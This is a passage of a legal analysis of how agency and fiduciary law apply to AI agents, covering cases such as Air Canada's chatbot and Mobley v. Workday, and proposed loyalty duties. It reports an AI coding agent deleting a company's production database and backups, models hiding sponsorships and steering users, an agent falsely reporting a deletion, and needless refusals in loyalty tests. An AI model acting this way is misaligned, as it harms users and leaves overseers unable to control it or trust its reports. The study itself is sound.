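The hospital might also decide that it wants the ultrasound machine. Ratification lets a principal approve an unauthorised act afterwards, with the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, the principal must consciously decide to approve the act, with full knowledge of the relevant events. Desai and Riedl describe a founder who ran much of his company with AI tools and in substance ratified the wrong prices his software had quoted to customers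 by honouring them.

Formally, he may not have ratified the sale, because ratification normally presupposes an agent. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case about an unlawful text-message advertisement, in which the court held that five companies could not have ratified the sender's act because the sender was not their agent. If software can never be an agent, then arguably nobody can ratify what it does. Courts can avoid this problem by treating the hospital's decision to keep the machine as the hospital's own acceptance of the sale. Ratification also requires knowledge of what is being approved, which will cause more trouble in practice. A finance director who glances at the monthly total of 4,000 orders has not knowingly approved the one that broke the rules.

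### What the organisation knows

Under section 5.03 of the Restatement, a principal generally has notice of what its agent knows, or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. Without this rule, an organisation could avoid notice of a letter's contents by having an employee open it.

In the earlier example, a disability claimant's letter from her neurologist ended up in another claimant's file. If a human caseworker had seen the letter there a week before her review and realised whose it was, the claimant could argue that the agency knew of her evidence, even if he told nobody. If the AI agent had instead processed that file a week earlier, in a separate session from which it retained nothing, a log would prove that the text of the letter passed through the model but wouldn't settle whether the agent "knew" about it. Kolt points out that determining what a model knows,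 and whether it reports this accurately, is an open scientific question. The claimant may do better to treat the agent as an instrument and argue that the agency had her letter in its own records all along.

That solution does not help when a case depends on whether somebody knowingly took advantage of a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a case involving two trading programs. B2C2 traded automatically on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault cut Quoine's program off from outside market prices, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers were mistaken about the price and that B2C2 must have known it, but no human at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened.

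The majority therefore examined the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had included the extreme price as a fallback in case market data failed, and the majority found that he had not done so to exploit anybody's mistake. The trades stood, and Quoine was liable for breach of contract. This reasoning relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that it did only what he had programmed it to do. The trial judge had left open what the law should be for a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own.

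If B2C2 had told a language model to maximise profit, and the model had detected the fault and traded on it, Quoine would have found no programmer who knew about the fault. If a human trader had noticed the same fault, the trader's knowledge would immediately have counted as B2C2's. B2C2 would thus be better off in court for having used an AI agent. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances. His approach would work just as well for a language model, since it doesn't require anyone to find out what the software had detected.

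### When the role-holder does wrong

An employer is liable for torts, or civil wrongs, that employees commit within the scope of their employment, however carefully the employer chose and trained them. Under section 7.07, an employee is a legal agent whose principal has the right to control how the work is done. The scope of employment covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control, but excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve the employer at all.

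An AI agent does work assigned by a deployer, who often controls it more closely than any employee. But it isn't a person, so it cannot be an employee, and a test of what it intended is difficult to apply. More fundamentally, an employer's liability for an employee's wrong depends on the employee having breached a duty of her own. An AI agent has no duties to breach, so unless the law treats its error as the deployer's own act, there is no wrong for the deployer to be liable for.

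The claimant also loses a second defendant. A human employee remains liable for her own torts even when her employer is liable too, and someone who makes a contract in another's name without authority usually has to compensate the other party. Claimants seldom sue an employee when they can sue an insured employer, so the financial loss is usually small. It becomes serious if the employer is bankrupt, immune or impossible to trace.

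The best-known attempt to make software a separate defendant came from Air Canada. Its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

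*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) uses the case as an example of an "errant tool", an AI agent that exceeds its user's wishes. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and binds no other court, but its rejection of the airline's excuse is hard to fault. Moffatt won, however, because the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. If the airline had tested the chatbot on ten thousand questions and this error had never appeared, it could have argued that nobody had been careless. If a well-trained call-centre employee had carelessly given the same advice, the airline would have been liable for her carelessness.

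Gervais and Nay deny that autonomy by itself creates a gap of this kind. They argue that judges infer intent from conduct and attribute it even to corporations, which have no minds, so legal intent has never been a description of someone's mental state. Agency law also routinely binds principals to acts they neither foresaw nor wanted. On their view, an AI agent that surprises its deployer is therefore nothing new, and the law can attribute its conduct to identifiable humans without making it a legal person. They support the premise about surprise with two experiments on whether AI agents keep pursuing a goal through repeated failures and whether they develop negotiation strategies that nobody programmed.

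Gervais and Nay's argument is convincing for contracts and defeats Air Canada's excuse, but it is less convincing for the careful airline. They include employer liability among the doctrines that already assign responsibility, but that doctrine needs a wrongful act by an employee. A court could supply one by asking whether the chatbot's advice would have been negligent coming from a human, and hold the airline liable if so. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin for the underlying principle that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. Gervais and Nay accept that existing doctrines need some modification. If that includes this change, they are right that autonomy leaves no gap here, but only once a court has made the change.

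California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They may not defend themselves by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The statute would have barred Air Canada's argument in California. But a claimant suing an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly would still have to show that the airline had done something wrong, or find a rule that imposes liability without fault.

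Careless use of the agency analogy could encourage deployers to control their AI agents less. Kolt warns that deployers could reduce their liability this way if liability depends on how much control a principal exercises. He would instead allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In the hospital's case, liability might fall on the hospital, which set the spending limit, or on the provider, which knows how often the model ignores such limits.

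### The provider as agent or principal

Under the instrument view, an AI cannot be a second defendant, but its provider could be, because it is a company. The leading test of this idea is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers, relying on federal discrimination statutes that cover "any agent" of an employer.

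In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, but let him proceed with claims that the software disadvantaged protected groups in practice. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* quotes her finding that the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" instead of applying the employers' criteria by rote. She found nothing in the statutes that distinguished delegating work to an automated agent from delegating it to a human one. In May 2025 she let the age claims proceed as a nationwide collective action, after Workday disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

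The case was still going in the summer of 2026, and nobody had yet proved that the software discriminated. In June, Lin largely denied Workday's newest motion to dismiss, according to *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026). ASE, an employers' association, reports that the surviving claims include some under California law and one that treats gaps in an applicant's employment as a proxy for disability. The law firm Duane Morris notes that the ruling was mainly procedural and did not decide the merits.

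Although Lin spoke of automated agents, the alleged legal agent is the company, Workday. It took on work from employers, acts on their behalf, and can be sued. Control is harder to establish. Employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or watch them operate, so it is odd to say that Workday acts subject to the employers' control. Chang replies that the Restatement requires only a right of control, even if the principal rarely uses it, and that a person can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control her professional judgement. Employers can reconfigure the software, audit its results, override it, or cancel the contract.

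This reply works better for some of those powers than for others. The power to cancel a contract doesn't make the supplier an agent, since any customer has that power. The power to override individual rejections looks much more like a principal's control, although it means little if the applicant receives the rejection before anyone at the employer has opened his file.

Chang would draw the boundary according to how much of the decision the employer has handed over. On this test, a vendor that screens and rejects applicants is an agent, while one that supplies a searchable database isn't. A vendor whose software only makes recommendations becomes an agent if recruiters almost always follow them. California's employment regulations of October 2025 similarly define an agent to include any person who exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer, even through an automated system.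 But the theory is of limited use for standing roles, because an employer can download a freely available model and run it itself. In that case no company has agreed to act on the employer's behalf, and the employer is the rejected applicant's only defendant.

In *Mobley* the provider is supposed to be working for the deployer. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, worries about the opposite relationship. She argues that the companies that design, build and market AI agents are "shadow principals" with persistent, extensive and hidden influence over an agent that is supposed to be acting for its user. Their influence is incomplete because the user also gives instructions. Lee thinks agency law cannot deal adequately with shadow principals and that their presence undermines the law's aims. She would adapt the law's existing tools rather than abandon them.

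One night the provider updates the model behind the hospital's purchasing agent, and from the next morning the agent favors suppliers whose websites it can read more easily. Nobody at the hospital asked for this change or knows about it. The Restatement allows two principals to appoint one agent for the same transaction. The provider is hard to treat as a second principal, though, because it takes no part in the purchase and the suppliers may never have heard of it. Before giving the agent a budget, the hospital would want to know that the provider can change its preferences, just as it would want to know if a human manager's former employer could change hers.

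### Keeping the agent within its authority

Attribution protects outsiders and gives the principal a strong reason to prevent acts it would have to pay for. Kolt examines how far the traditional ways of preventing such acts carry over to AI agents. He uses agency law as a guide to the problems and does not claim it applies directly to software.

Kolt begins with the problem that a principal usually knows less than its agent about how good the agent is and what it has done. The law requires a legal agent to disclose facts that the principal would want to know, but a similar requirement for AI agents is hard to enforce when nobody can be sure what those agents know. Authority is also a problem because instructions are never complete. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from an investment of $100,000. The user doesn't specify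 which platform to use, what to sell or how to advertise it. A human agent must interpret such an instruction reasonably and sometimes has to ask for clarification. Kolt suggests that developers train AI agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that the agents ask more often.

When instructions are incomplete, the duty of loyalty normally obliges a human agent to fill the gaps in the principal's favour. AI agents owe no such duty, and profit-seeking companies develop the most advanced ones. Delegation adds a further difficulty. A legal agent may appoint a subagent only with authority, and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Some AI agents can create other agents to carry out parts of a task. If one of those agents pays the wrong supplier, the AI agent that created it cannot be responsible to anybody, so the hospital has no intermediary to hold responsible,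 as it would if a human manager had delegated the task.

Desai and Riedl think that software engineering can solve several of these problems better than the law could. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for technical means of doing so. Their main example is the API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. If the hospital forbids a human manager to spend more than $20,000, it can only discipline her after she does, whereas the operator of a payment system can make the system refuse the request. They also propose training models to avoid undesired behaviour, though they concede that computer science has neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest. Finally, they suggest having agents explain their actions, including before they carry them out, so that users can intervene.

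When a programmer can state a limit precisely, building it into the system is surely better than imposing a duty to respect it. A spending cap enforced by the payment system works even on an agent that has misunderstood its instructions or doesn't care about its reputation. But a hospital's $100,000 cap is much less help in preventing the purchase of an ultrasound machine that falls within the cap but that no ward needs.

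### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the data of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, published a long account on X the next day, which Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes. According to Crane, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database, which held the company's live data. The same API call also deleted the backups that PocketOS kept with its cloud provider, Railway. The outage lasted 30 hours. Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway have since said the data is restored.

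A coding agent on a single job hardly holds a standing role, but the case is a useful test because a staff engineer might have had the same access. The question of actual authority is easy, because no reasonable engineer would understand a coding task to include destroying the live database and its backups. PocketOS did not ratify the deletion either, since its founder condemned it publicly to several million readers.

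PocketOS may still have to treat the deletion as its own act. If the agent used access that PocketOS had issued, Railway can argue that it received what looked like a valid instruction from its customer. The rental businesses that lost their data for 30 hours have contracts with PocketOS, and PocketOS could not defend itself against them by saying that the agent exceeded its task. If they sued for harm under California law, AB 316 would prevent PocketOS from arguing in its defense that the AI acted autonomously.

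PocketOS cannot hold Cursor's agent to account as it could a human engineer. Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires a legal agent to act only within its actual authority. An engineer who deleted the database on his own initiative would have breached that duty, and PocketOS could have sued him as well as dismissed him. Cursor's agent had no such duty. PocketOS can seek redress from the companies behind the agent, and AB 316 would stop Cursor, which is based in San Francisco, from arguing in its defense that the model acted by itself. But Cursor could still point to the access that PocketOS gave the agent, and to a cloud service that let one command erase the backups along with the database.

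The incident supports Desai and Riedl's argument in one respect and weakens it in another. Railway could have required a second person to confirm the deletion of a live database, or kept the backups where the same command couldn't reach them. Either would have helped PocketOS more than a right to sue an engineer. But the deletion went through an API, the kind of safeguard Desai and Riedl rely on, and the API didn't block it. Unless PocketOS can prove a defect under product liability law, its claims against Cursor and Railway will depend largely on its contracts with them, and software companies usually write those contracts to limit their liability.

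## Loyalty and care: fiduciary duties without a human fiduciary

A spending cap doesn't stop a hospital's purchasing manager from ordering gloves from her brother's company when another supplier is cheaper. Each order is within her authority, and the hospital may never notice. The law's main protection against this is her fiduciary duty to the hospital. An AI agent in her job might favor business partners of the company that built it, and it owes the hospital no legal duty to ignore them. Legal scholars disagree about whether the law should impose a fiduciary duty on the agent itself or on the companies behind it, and some think AI agents are not yet fit for any role that depends on one.

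### What a fiduciary owes

American agency law imposes four main duties on a legal agent. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, matches them to sections of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Loyalty requires the agent to act solely for the principal in everything within the relationship. The agent may not take secret benefits from its position, serve someone else with a conflicting interest unless everyone consents, or use the principal's confidential information for other purposes. Care requires the competence and diligence that agents in similar circumstances normally show. Obedience requires the agent to stay within its authority and follow lawful instructions. Disclosure requires it to pass on facts the principal would want to know.

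The purchasing manager could breach all four duties with one order of gloves if she favours her brother, doesn't compare prices, ignores an instruction to use approved suppliers, and tells nobody that he owns the company. She could also be loyal but bad at her job, or disloyal but good enough at it that her brother's gloves cost only slightly more than the best price available. Disloyalty is harder to detect than carelessness because disloyal work often looks competent.

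### Why the law takes away secret profits

Mark Riedl and Deven Desai give a simple case in *AI Agents and the Law*. A buyer sends an agent to get 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills the buyer for $10,000 and keeps the difference. The buyer has the widgets at a price he was willing to pay, but the duty of loyalty entitles him to the $1,000.

In that case the buyer has plainly lost money. Suppose instead that no seller would accept less than $10,000, and that the seller gives the agent $1,000 of its own money as thanks. The buyer may have lost nothing, but the agent must still hand the $1,000 over to him unless he agreed to let her keep it. Similarly, a lawyer who trades shares on a client's confidential information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client suffers no harm (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, *Designing Loyalty*, 2026).

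The rule is strict partly because losses are hard to prove. The buyer would have to show what a loyal agent would have paid, and the disloyal agent knows the most about that. If agents had to repay only the losses that principals could prove, an agent could accept every commission offered and at worst have to give a few back. The rule also means that the court doesn't have to decide whether the commission changed the agent's mind, which she may not know herself.

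The remedy of making a fiduciary give up improper profits suits AI agents well. An AI agent cannot keep money for itself, so a seller that wants to buy its favour has to pay the provider or the deployer, and the payment will normally appear in that company's accounts. A court could order the company to give up the money without finding out what the model "intended". But fiduciary law normally takes profits only from someone who owed a duty or knowingly helped a fiduciary breach one, so the remedy depends on who the fiduciary is.

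### An agent that follows instructions and is still disloyal

Riedl and Desai use an example to separate loyalty from alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human wishes and values. A user asks an AI agent for a phonograph costing less than $500. Two sellers offer the same one, at $450 and $425. The agent buys it for $450 because the company that deploys the agent has a deal with that seller. AI companies mostly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The agent was helpful, because the user got the right phonograph within budget, and it did no apparent harm. But a human agent who did the same would have breached her duty of loyalty, and the user, who overpaid by $25, may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

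Loyalty governs the choices an instruction leaves open, and even good values can interfere with it. In another version of the example, the agent pays more because the seller has promised to fight animal cruelty, a cause the agent was trained to favour. Nobody takes a commission, and many users would approve, but the agent has spent the user's money to serve its developer's idea of harmlessness.

Models rank instructions by who gives them, which makes the problem worse for consumers. OpenAI's published rules of February 2025 put the platform's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third, so a shopper's wishes come last. A hospital that deploys its own purchasing agent is better placed, because it writes the developer's instructions. Its main worry is the provider, whose instructions outrank the hospital's and which can also shape the model through training.

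Complete loyalty to the user would be dangerous too. Cheong and colleagues warn against an "AI henchman" that ignores its provider's safety limits to please a user. Fiduciary law has never required such loyalty, since a legal agent owes obedience only to lawful instructions. The hard part is letting the provider impose safety limits without also letting it impose its commercial preferences, because both reach the model through the same channels.

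### Testing agents for loyalty

Experiments suggest that a deployer can make an agent disloyal just by writing a paragraph of instructions. Cheong and colleagues describe one from 2026, in which Addison Wu and colleagues tested 23 language models, some of them the best available and some older, on commercial recommendations. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. They also promoted predatory services such as payday loans when the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, called for it. They did this mostly by leaving things out and choosing what to emphasise, rather than by lying. An experiment of this kind can't show how many deployers have written such instructions.

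In *Loyal Agent Evals*, commissioned by the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, Greenwood (2026) tested whether a model behaves loyally when its instructions require it. Greenwood gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a list of fiduciary duties and a file listing what the user had authorised, such as purchases of up to $200 from approved vendors. The model responded to 47 requests, 40 from consumers and seven from businesses. Simple programs checked for specific behaviours, such as asking for confirmation before a purchase, and a larger model judged whether each response matched what a good fiduciary would have done.

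The judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer responses and all seven business ones. The seven consumer failures were all unnecessary refusals. Asked for the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, the model replied that valuations were outside its authorisation. It also declined to recommend a restaurant because its approved vendors were Apple and Amazon, though a human assistant would be expected to understand that a list of approved vendors doesn't forbid answering questions.

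The results provide much less evidence about loyalty. The check for conflicts of interest applied to only three of the 47 scenarios. The model passed all three, but in one of them, a search for a television, it never clearly disclosed the affiliate relationships as it was supposed to. In another scenario, the model was supposed to disclose a commission that the request did not mention, and an earlier version of the scoring had counted its silence as a pass. The score of 47 out of 47 on asking for confirmation is also less impressive than it looks, since it includes the Honda response, where there was no purchase to confirm. The model also produced only text and did not buy anything. A current model would probably refuse less often, but 47 short exchanges cannot show whether it would turn down a commission in month eight of a standing role.

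The two experiments suggest that an agent's loyalty depends heavily on who writes its instructions. If so, there is an obvious case for imposing the duty of loyalty on whoever writes the instructions, but some scholars would impose it on the agent.

### Could the agent itself owe the duty?

Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, starts from the principle that nobody should run a business unless the law can subject them to duties and hold them accountable. An AI manager is therefore a "nonstarter" unless it can assume a human manager's fiduciary duties. To do that, it must be capable of being a legal person, which has both technological and legal preconditions. An AI manager that met them could take on duties by contract with the firm's owners, who would keep the right to approve certain decisions and to remove the AI.

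No AI agent passes this test today, since none is a legal person. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, Rhee (2025) nevertheless finds the idea of AI managers compelling. In Rhee's view, the technology must first achieve self-awareness, agency and human-like general intelligence, and AI managers should be confined to private firms that are not corporations. The law already allows one company to manage another in such firms, so a non-human manager would be less novel there.

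A sceptic will reply that a duty means little to a manager that loses nothing by breaching it. Rhee's answer is that if third parties can hold the owners liable for what the AI manager does, the owners have a reason to monitor it closely and remove it when it goes wrong. This is sensible, but most of it would work without making the AI a person. A hospital can already monitor its purchasing agent and switch it off, and a contract can bind the provider. Rhee's scheme relies on humans who stand to lose money to discipline the AI, which is a reason to give the duty to those humans.

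Li (2024), in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Li argues that whether software can do what a fiduciary role is meant to do matters more than whether it fits the theory of a fiduciary. She draws on the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who wrote that society needs compassionate judgment rather than compassionate judges. Independent directors are meant to exercise judgment free of management's influence, but decades of reform have failed to secure this. Li would therefore appoint AI systems as independent directors alongside human ones, with duties of care and loyalty adapted to the way the systems work.

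Resnick (2026), in *The Independence Illusion*, defends the proposal with examples of how badly independence works among human directors, who, unlike an AI system, have friends and careers to protect. The board of Jack Dorsey's company Block paid $300 million for Tidal, a struggling music-streaming company owned by his friend Jay-Z. A Delaware court called the purchase a terrible decision by all accounts but dismissed the shareholders' suit, because friendship alone does not disqualify a director. In another case, the Delaware Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director who co-owned a private aeroplane with the interested party. Resnick concludes that judges are relying on impressions to distinguish between friendships.

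The usual objection is that an AI system carries its designers' biases. Resnick replies that it should be compared with human directors, and that people can test and correct software: "We can patch an algorithm. We cannot patch a friendship." He has a point, since a company can put the same question to a model a thousand times with one detail changed, which no human director would tolerate. But anyone who can correct a model can also bias it. A model that owes the chief executive nothing may still favour the company that trained it, and shareholders are much less likely to hear about a change in training than about a shared aeroplane.

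A further difficulty is that an artificial director can be free of conflicts of interest without owing a duty, and better engineering would not change this. When a human director breaches her duty of loyalty, the company can claim her profits and demand compensation. After a breach by Li's artificial director, the company would have a standard for criticising the decision but nobody to collect from. Genasci Smith and colleagues reject this approach because a duty that falls on software without legal personality or assets is unenforceable.

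### The companies behind the agent

In an August 2026 brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King propose imposing a duty of loyalty on developers, which train the underlying models, and on deployers, which put the agents in front of users. They argue that companies can steer an agent towards their own products or partners without users seeing it happen. They cite Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from competing websites. Amazon has an incentive to favour its own products and advertisers, and users don't learn how the agent weighs them against the alternatives. The example shows a motive for steering rather than actual steering, but fiduciary law treats an undisclosed motive as a problem in its own right.

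Disclosure alone would not be enough, in their view. A warning helps only someone who has time to read it and can compare the options, and a person who delegates a task never sees the options that the agent passed over. They propose that companies should:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent;
- not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests;
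- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- get the user's consent before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions.

Genasci Smith and colleagues answer the objection that a company cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders by pointing to hospitals and financial firms, whose duties to patients and clients sometimes override those to shareholders. The duty they propose would cover only what the agent does with authority that the user has delegated. American law on workplace pensions similarly makes a firm a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions, so a bank can be loyal in managing a customer's pension and still try to sell that customer a mortgage.

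They think this will take legislation, or at least regulation. Under agency law, a principal must control the agent, and a shopper does not control Amazon. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, thinks courts can start now. He relies on the wider law of fiduciary relationships, which judges have long recognised in new settings by looking at the facts. For an AI system, those facts are how the company markets and designs it, how it presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. If a chatbot introduces itself as your financial adviser, its deployer can owe you duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. Boilerplate terms of service should not be able to disclaim those duties.

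The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Control matters in agency law, but trustees are fiduciaries too, and beneficiaries don't usually control them. Marks can therefore be right about courts even if Genasci Smith and colleagues are right about agency. Under his approach, though, the duty depends on how each system presents itself, so a deployer may not know until after a lawsuit whether it was a fiduciary, and a cautious one will have its agent repeatedly deny being an adviser. A statute would be clearer, but it would first have to be passed.

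Both proposals are designed for consumers and need some adjustment for standing roles in institutions. A shopper faces a deployer whose interests may conflict with hers. When a hospital deploys a purchasing agent, the hospital is the one that needs protection, so the provider would have to owe it the duty. Large institutions could ask for that duty by contract. Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none included a duty of loyalty and all left users with most of the risk of relying on the product.

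But providers do accept such duties when customers can't buy without them. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court held that a client's communications with a non-lawyer can stay privileged if that person acts as the lawyer's agent and is needed for the legal advice. Greenwood reports that companies selling software to law firms therefore routinely agree to act as the firm's confidential agent within set limits. He suggests that AI providers likewise sell loyalty as a premium service, with defined duties that outsiders can test. This would work for a hospital with a good procurement department, but its patients, who have no contract with the provider, would depend on the hospital to demand it.

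### "Not ready to be Agents"

Cheong and colleagues argue that current AI agents can't fill the legal role. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but a model trainer, a hosting company, an application developer and a user all shape what an AI agent does. (Lee's "shadow principals" are part of the same problem.) They also argue that AI agents can't perform the four duties, and that the threat of liability can't correct them because the agents have nothing to lose.

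The evidence for poor performance is substantial. In one set of tests they cite, an agent disclosed 124 emails containing bank details and medical records after a stranger described the request as urgent. Another agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. An agent also assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names that were still in its working memory. That last failure bears on disclosure, because a principal who can't trust an agent's report of its own actions has to check everything. The cost of a task is also hard to disclose in advance, since the computing one model uses on the same coding task can vary thirtyfold between runs.

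Much of this evidence will soon be out of date, as the paper concedes. Engineers can work on an agent's tendency to leak emails to strangers, and human assistants fall for urgent requests too. The argument about care will stay relevant longer. Courts judge a surgeon against what careful surgeons do, a standard that developed over decades through licensing, professional codes and malpractice cases. AI agents have no such standard, and a benchmark score is a poor substitute. However, a court could apply the human standard to an AI agent, as it could to Air Canada's chatbot, without waiting for a profession of AI agents to form.

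The better reply to Cheong and colleagues is that an agent's unfitness doesn't excuse the firm that appointed it. If a hospital put a ten-year-old in charge of purchasing, the child's incapacity would be a reason to hold the hospital responsible. Cheong and colleagues largely accept this. They want statutes that divide duties among the companies in the supply chain, and they suggest shifting the burden of proof to whichever company holds the evidence. Without that shift, each company could blame the others, because an outsider can't tell whether the trainer, the developer or nobody in particular caused a biased recommendation.

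Cheong and colleagues disagree with Marks about what to do in the meantime. They want builders to state plainly that their products are not fiduciaries and owe users no loyalty. Marks would not let a company win a user's trust and then disclaim the duty in its terms. A clear warning at the start is more honest than a clause deep in the terms. But if a product is presented as an adviser and behaves like one for six months, most people will have forgotten the warning, and Marks is right to look at what they relied on.

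### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. It would require large online platforms to admit AI agents that their users had authorised, and require those agents to serve the users loyally. The June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), requires an agent to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. This addresses the worry that agents lack professional standards by applying a human standard to them. The agent must keep records of its actions in real time. It may not use the user's data for advertising or pass its authority to another company's AI system without the user's express permission. No contract or terms of service can waive these duties.

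The draft's wording shows how awkward it is to give duties to software. It forbids the agent to act in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", but the company behind the agent, not the agent itself, gains from a phonograph that costs $25 too much. Other clauses, which forbid foreseeable harm and conduct contrary to the user's reasonable expectations, would probably cover the case. The provider must take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and a pattern of violations by an agent counts as the provider's own for enforcement purposes. A provider that took such measures would therefore have a good defence to a fine for a single disloyal purchase.

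The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the Act and treat each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. This addresses a weakness of private lawsuits, since few people would sue over $25 and, as Genasci Smith and colleagues note, most victims of steering would never know about it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when it acts without authorisation. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. It is also a consumer bill about large online platforms, so it would do little for an institution whose own AI agent favours somebody else.

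### An AI analyst with a fund to favour

Suppose an investment adviser manages $400,000 for each of its 600 clients. It gives an AI agent the standing role of fund analyst, and each quarter the agent recommends which funds the clients should hold. Two funds track the same index, but one charges 0.05% a year and the other 0.15%. The company that provides the agent's model owns the more expensive fund. The agent recommends that fund, citing the quality of its reporting, and the adviser moves all $240 million into it.

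Each client now pays an extra $400 a year, or $240,000 in total. The provider collects $360,000 a year in fees. If a human analyst had made the same recommendation for a secret commission, the adviser could have dismissed her and recovered the commission without proving that the money had influenced her. But here nobody at the adviser has taken anything. The provider may have trained the model to favor the provider's fund, or the model may have learned to do so from the provider's marketing in its internet training data, and the agent's explanation would probably be the same either way.

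American law treats the adviser as the clients' fiduciary. In a 2019 interpretation of the Investment Advisers Act, which also covers automated advisers, the Securities and Exchange Commission said that an adviser must act in its clients' best interest and must eliminate or fully disclose any conflict that might incline it, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that is not disinterested. In 2023 the Commission proposed a stricter rule for predictive technology that would have required firms to eliminate or neutralise some conflicts rather than just disclose them. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

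Even the stricter rule would probably have missed this case, because it covered technology that considered the interests of the firm or people associated with it, and this adviser has no stake in the fund. A client could argue that the analyst's bias unconsciously influenced the adviser, but that would stretch a rule about the adviser's own conflicts. Her better claim is that the adviser was careless to hire an analyst without asking what else the analyst's maker sold. Wolk (2026), in *How To Reconcile AI Opacity And Advisers' Fiduciary Duties*, observes that the standards for advisers assumed that human judgement drove every recommendation. Using an AI analyst instead of a human one turns a case about loyalty into one about care. The client then normally has to prove her loss, and the provider keeps its $360,000.

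A provider's duty of loyalty would change this result more than any other proposal above. If Congress extended the Stanford brief's proposal from consumers to firms, the provider would have to disclose its fund and avoid steering the adviser towards it, and a court could take away the fees if it did not. The provider also could not market its own products using what it learned from the agent's work, such as which clients were about to sell. Under Marks's approach, the result would depend on whether the provider had sold the system as an independent analyst or as a general-purpose model that the adviser chose to use for this job. If the agent itself owed the duty, as Li proposes, the clients would have a valid claim against the agent, but it would have no assets to pay them.

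The adviser doesn't have to wait for any of this. Before giving the agent the role, it can require the provider to list every fund it has an interest in and promise not to favour them. It can also run the same comparison with the funds' names swapped, which would be impossible with a human analyst. If the recommendation follows the name rather than the fee, the agent is biased, whatever the cause. The test won't catch subtler biases, such as giving weight to a feature that only the provider's fund has, and the adviser will have to repeat it each time the provider updates the model.

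## Caseworkers and officials: delegating public power and giving reasons

The woman in the earlier example, whose disability payments stopped after the mail room misfiled her neurologist's letter, cannot switch to another benefits agency the way an investor who distrusts her adviser's AI analyst can switch firms. The agency can also end her income without her agreement. Public law protects her by imposing conditions on the agency. A statute must give someone the power to decide her case, and that person, or someone who may lawfully act for them, must make the decision. She can often demand reasons and can usually appeal. An AI agent can do much of a caseworker's job within these conditions, but legal systems disagree about how much, especially when a decision involves discretion.

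### Who may use the power

Statutes usually give a power to the holder of an office, such as a minister or a commissioner of taxation, so Parliament knows whom to question and claimants know whom to sue. The officeholder is generally not allowed to pass the power on. Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains in *AI and Public Law* that an officeholder who improperly hands over a decision may also escape responsibility for it.

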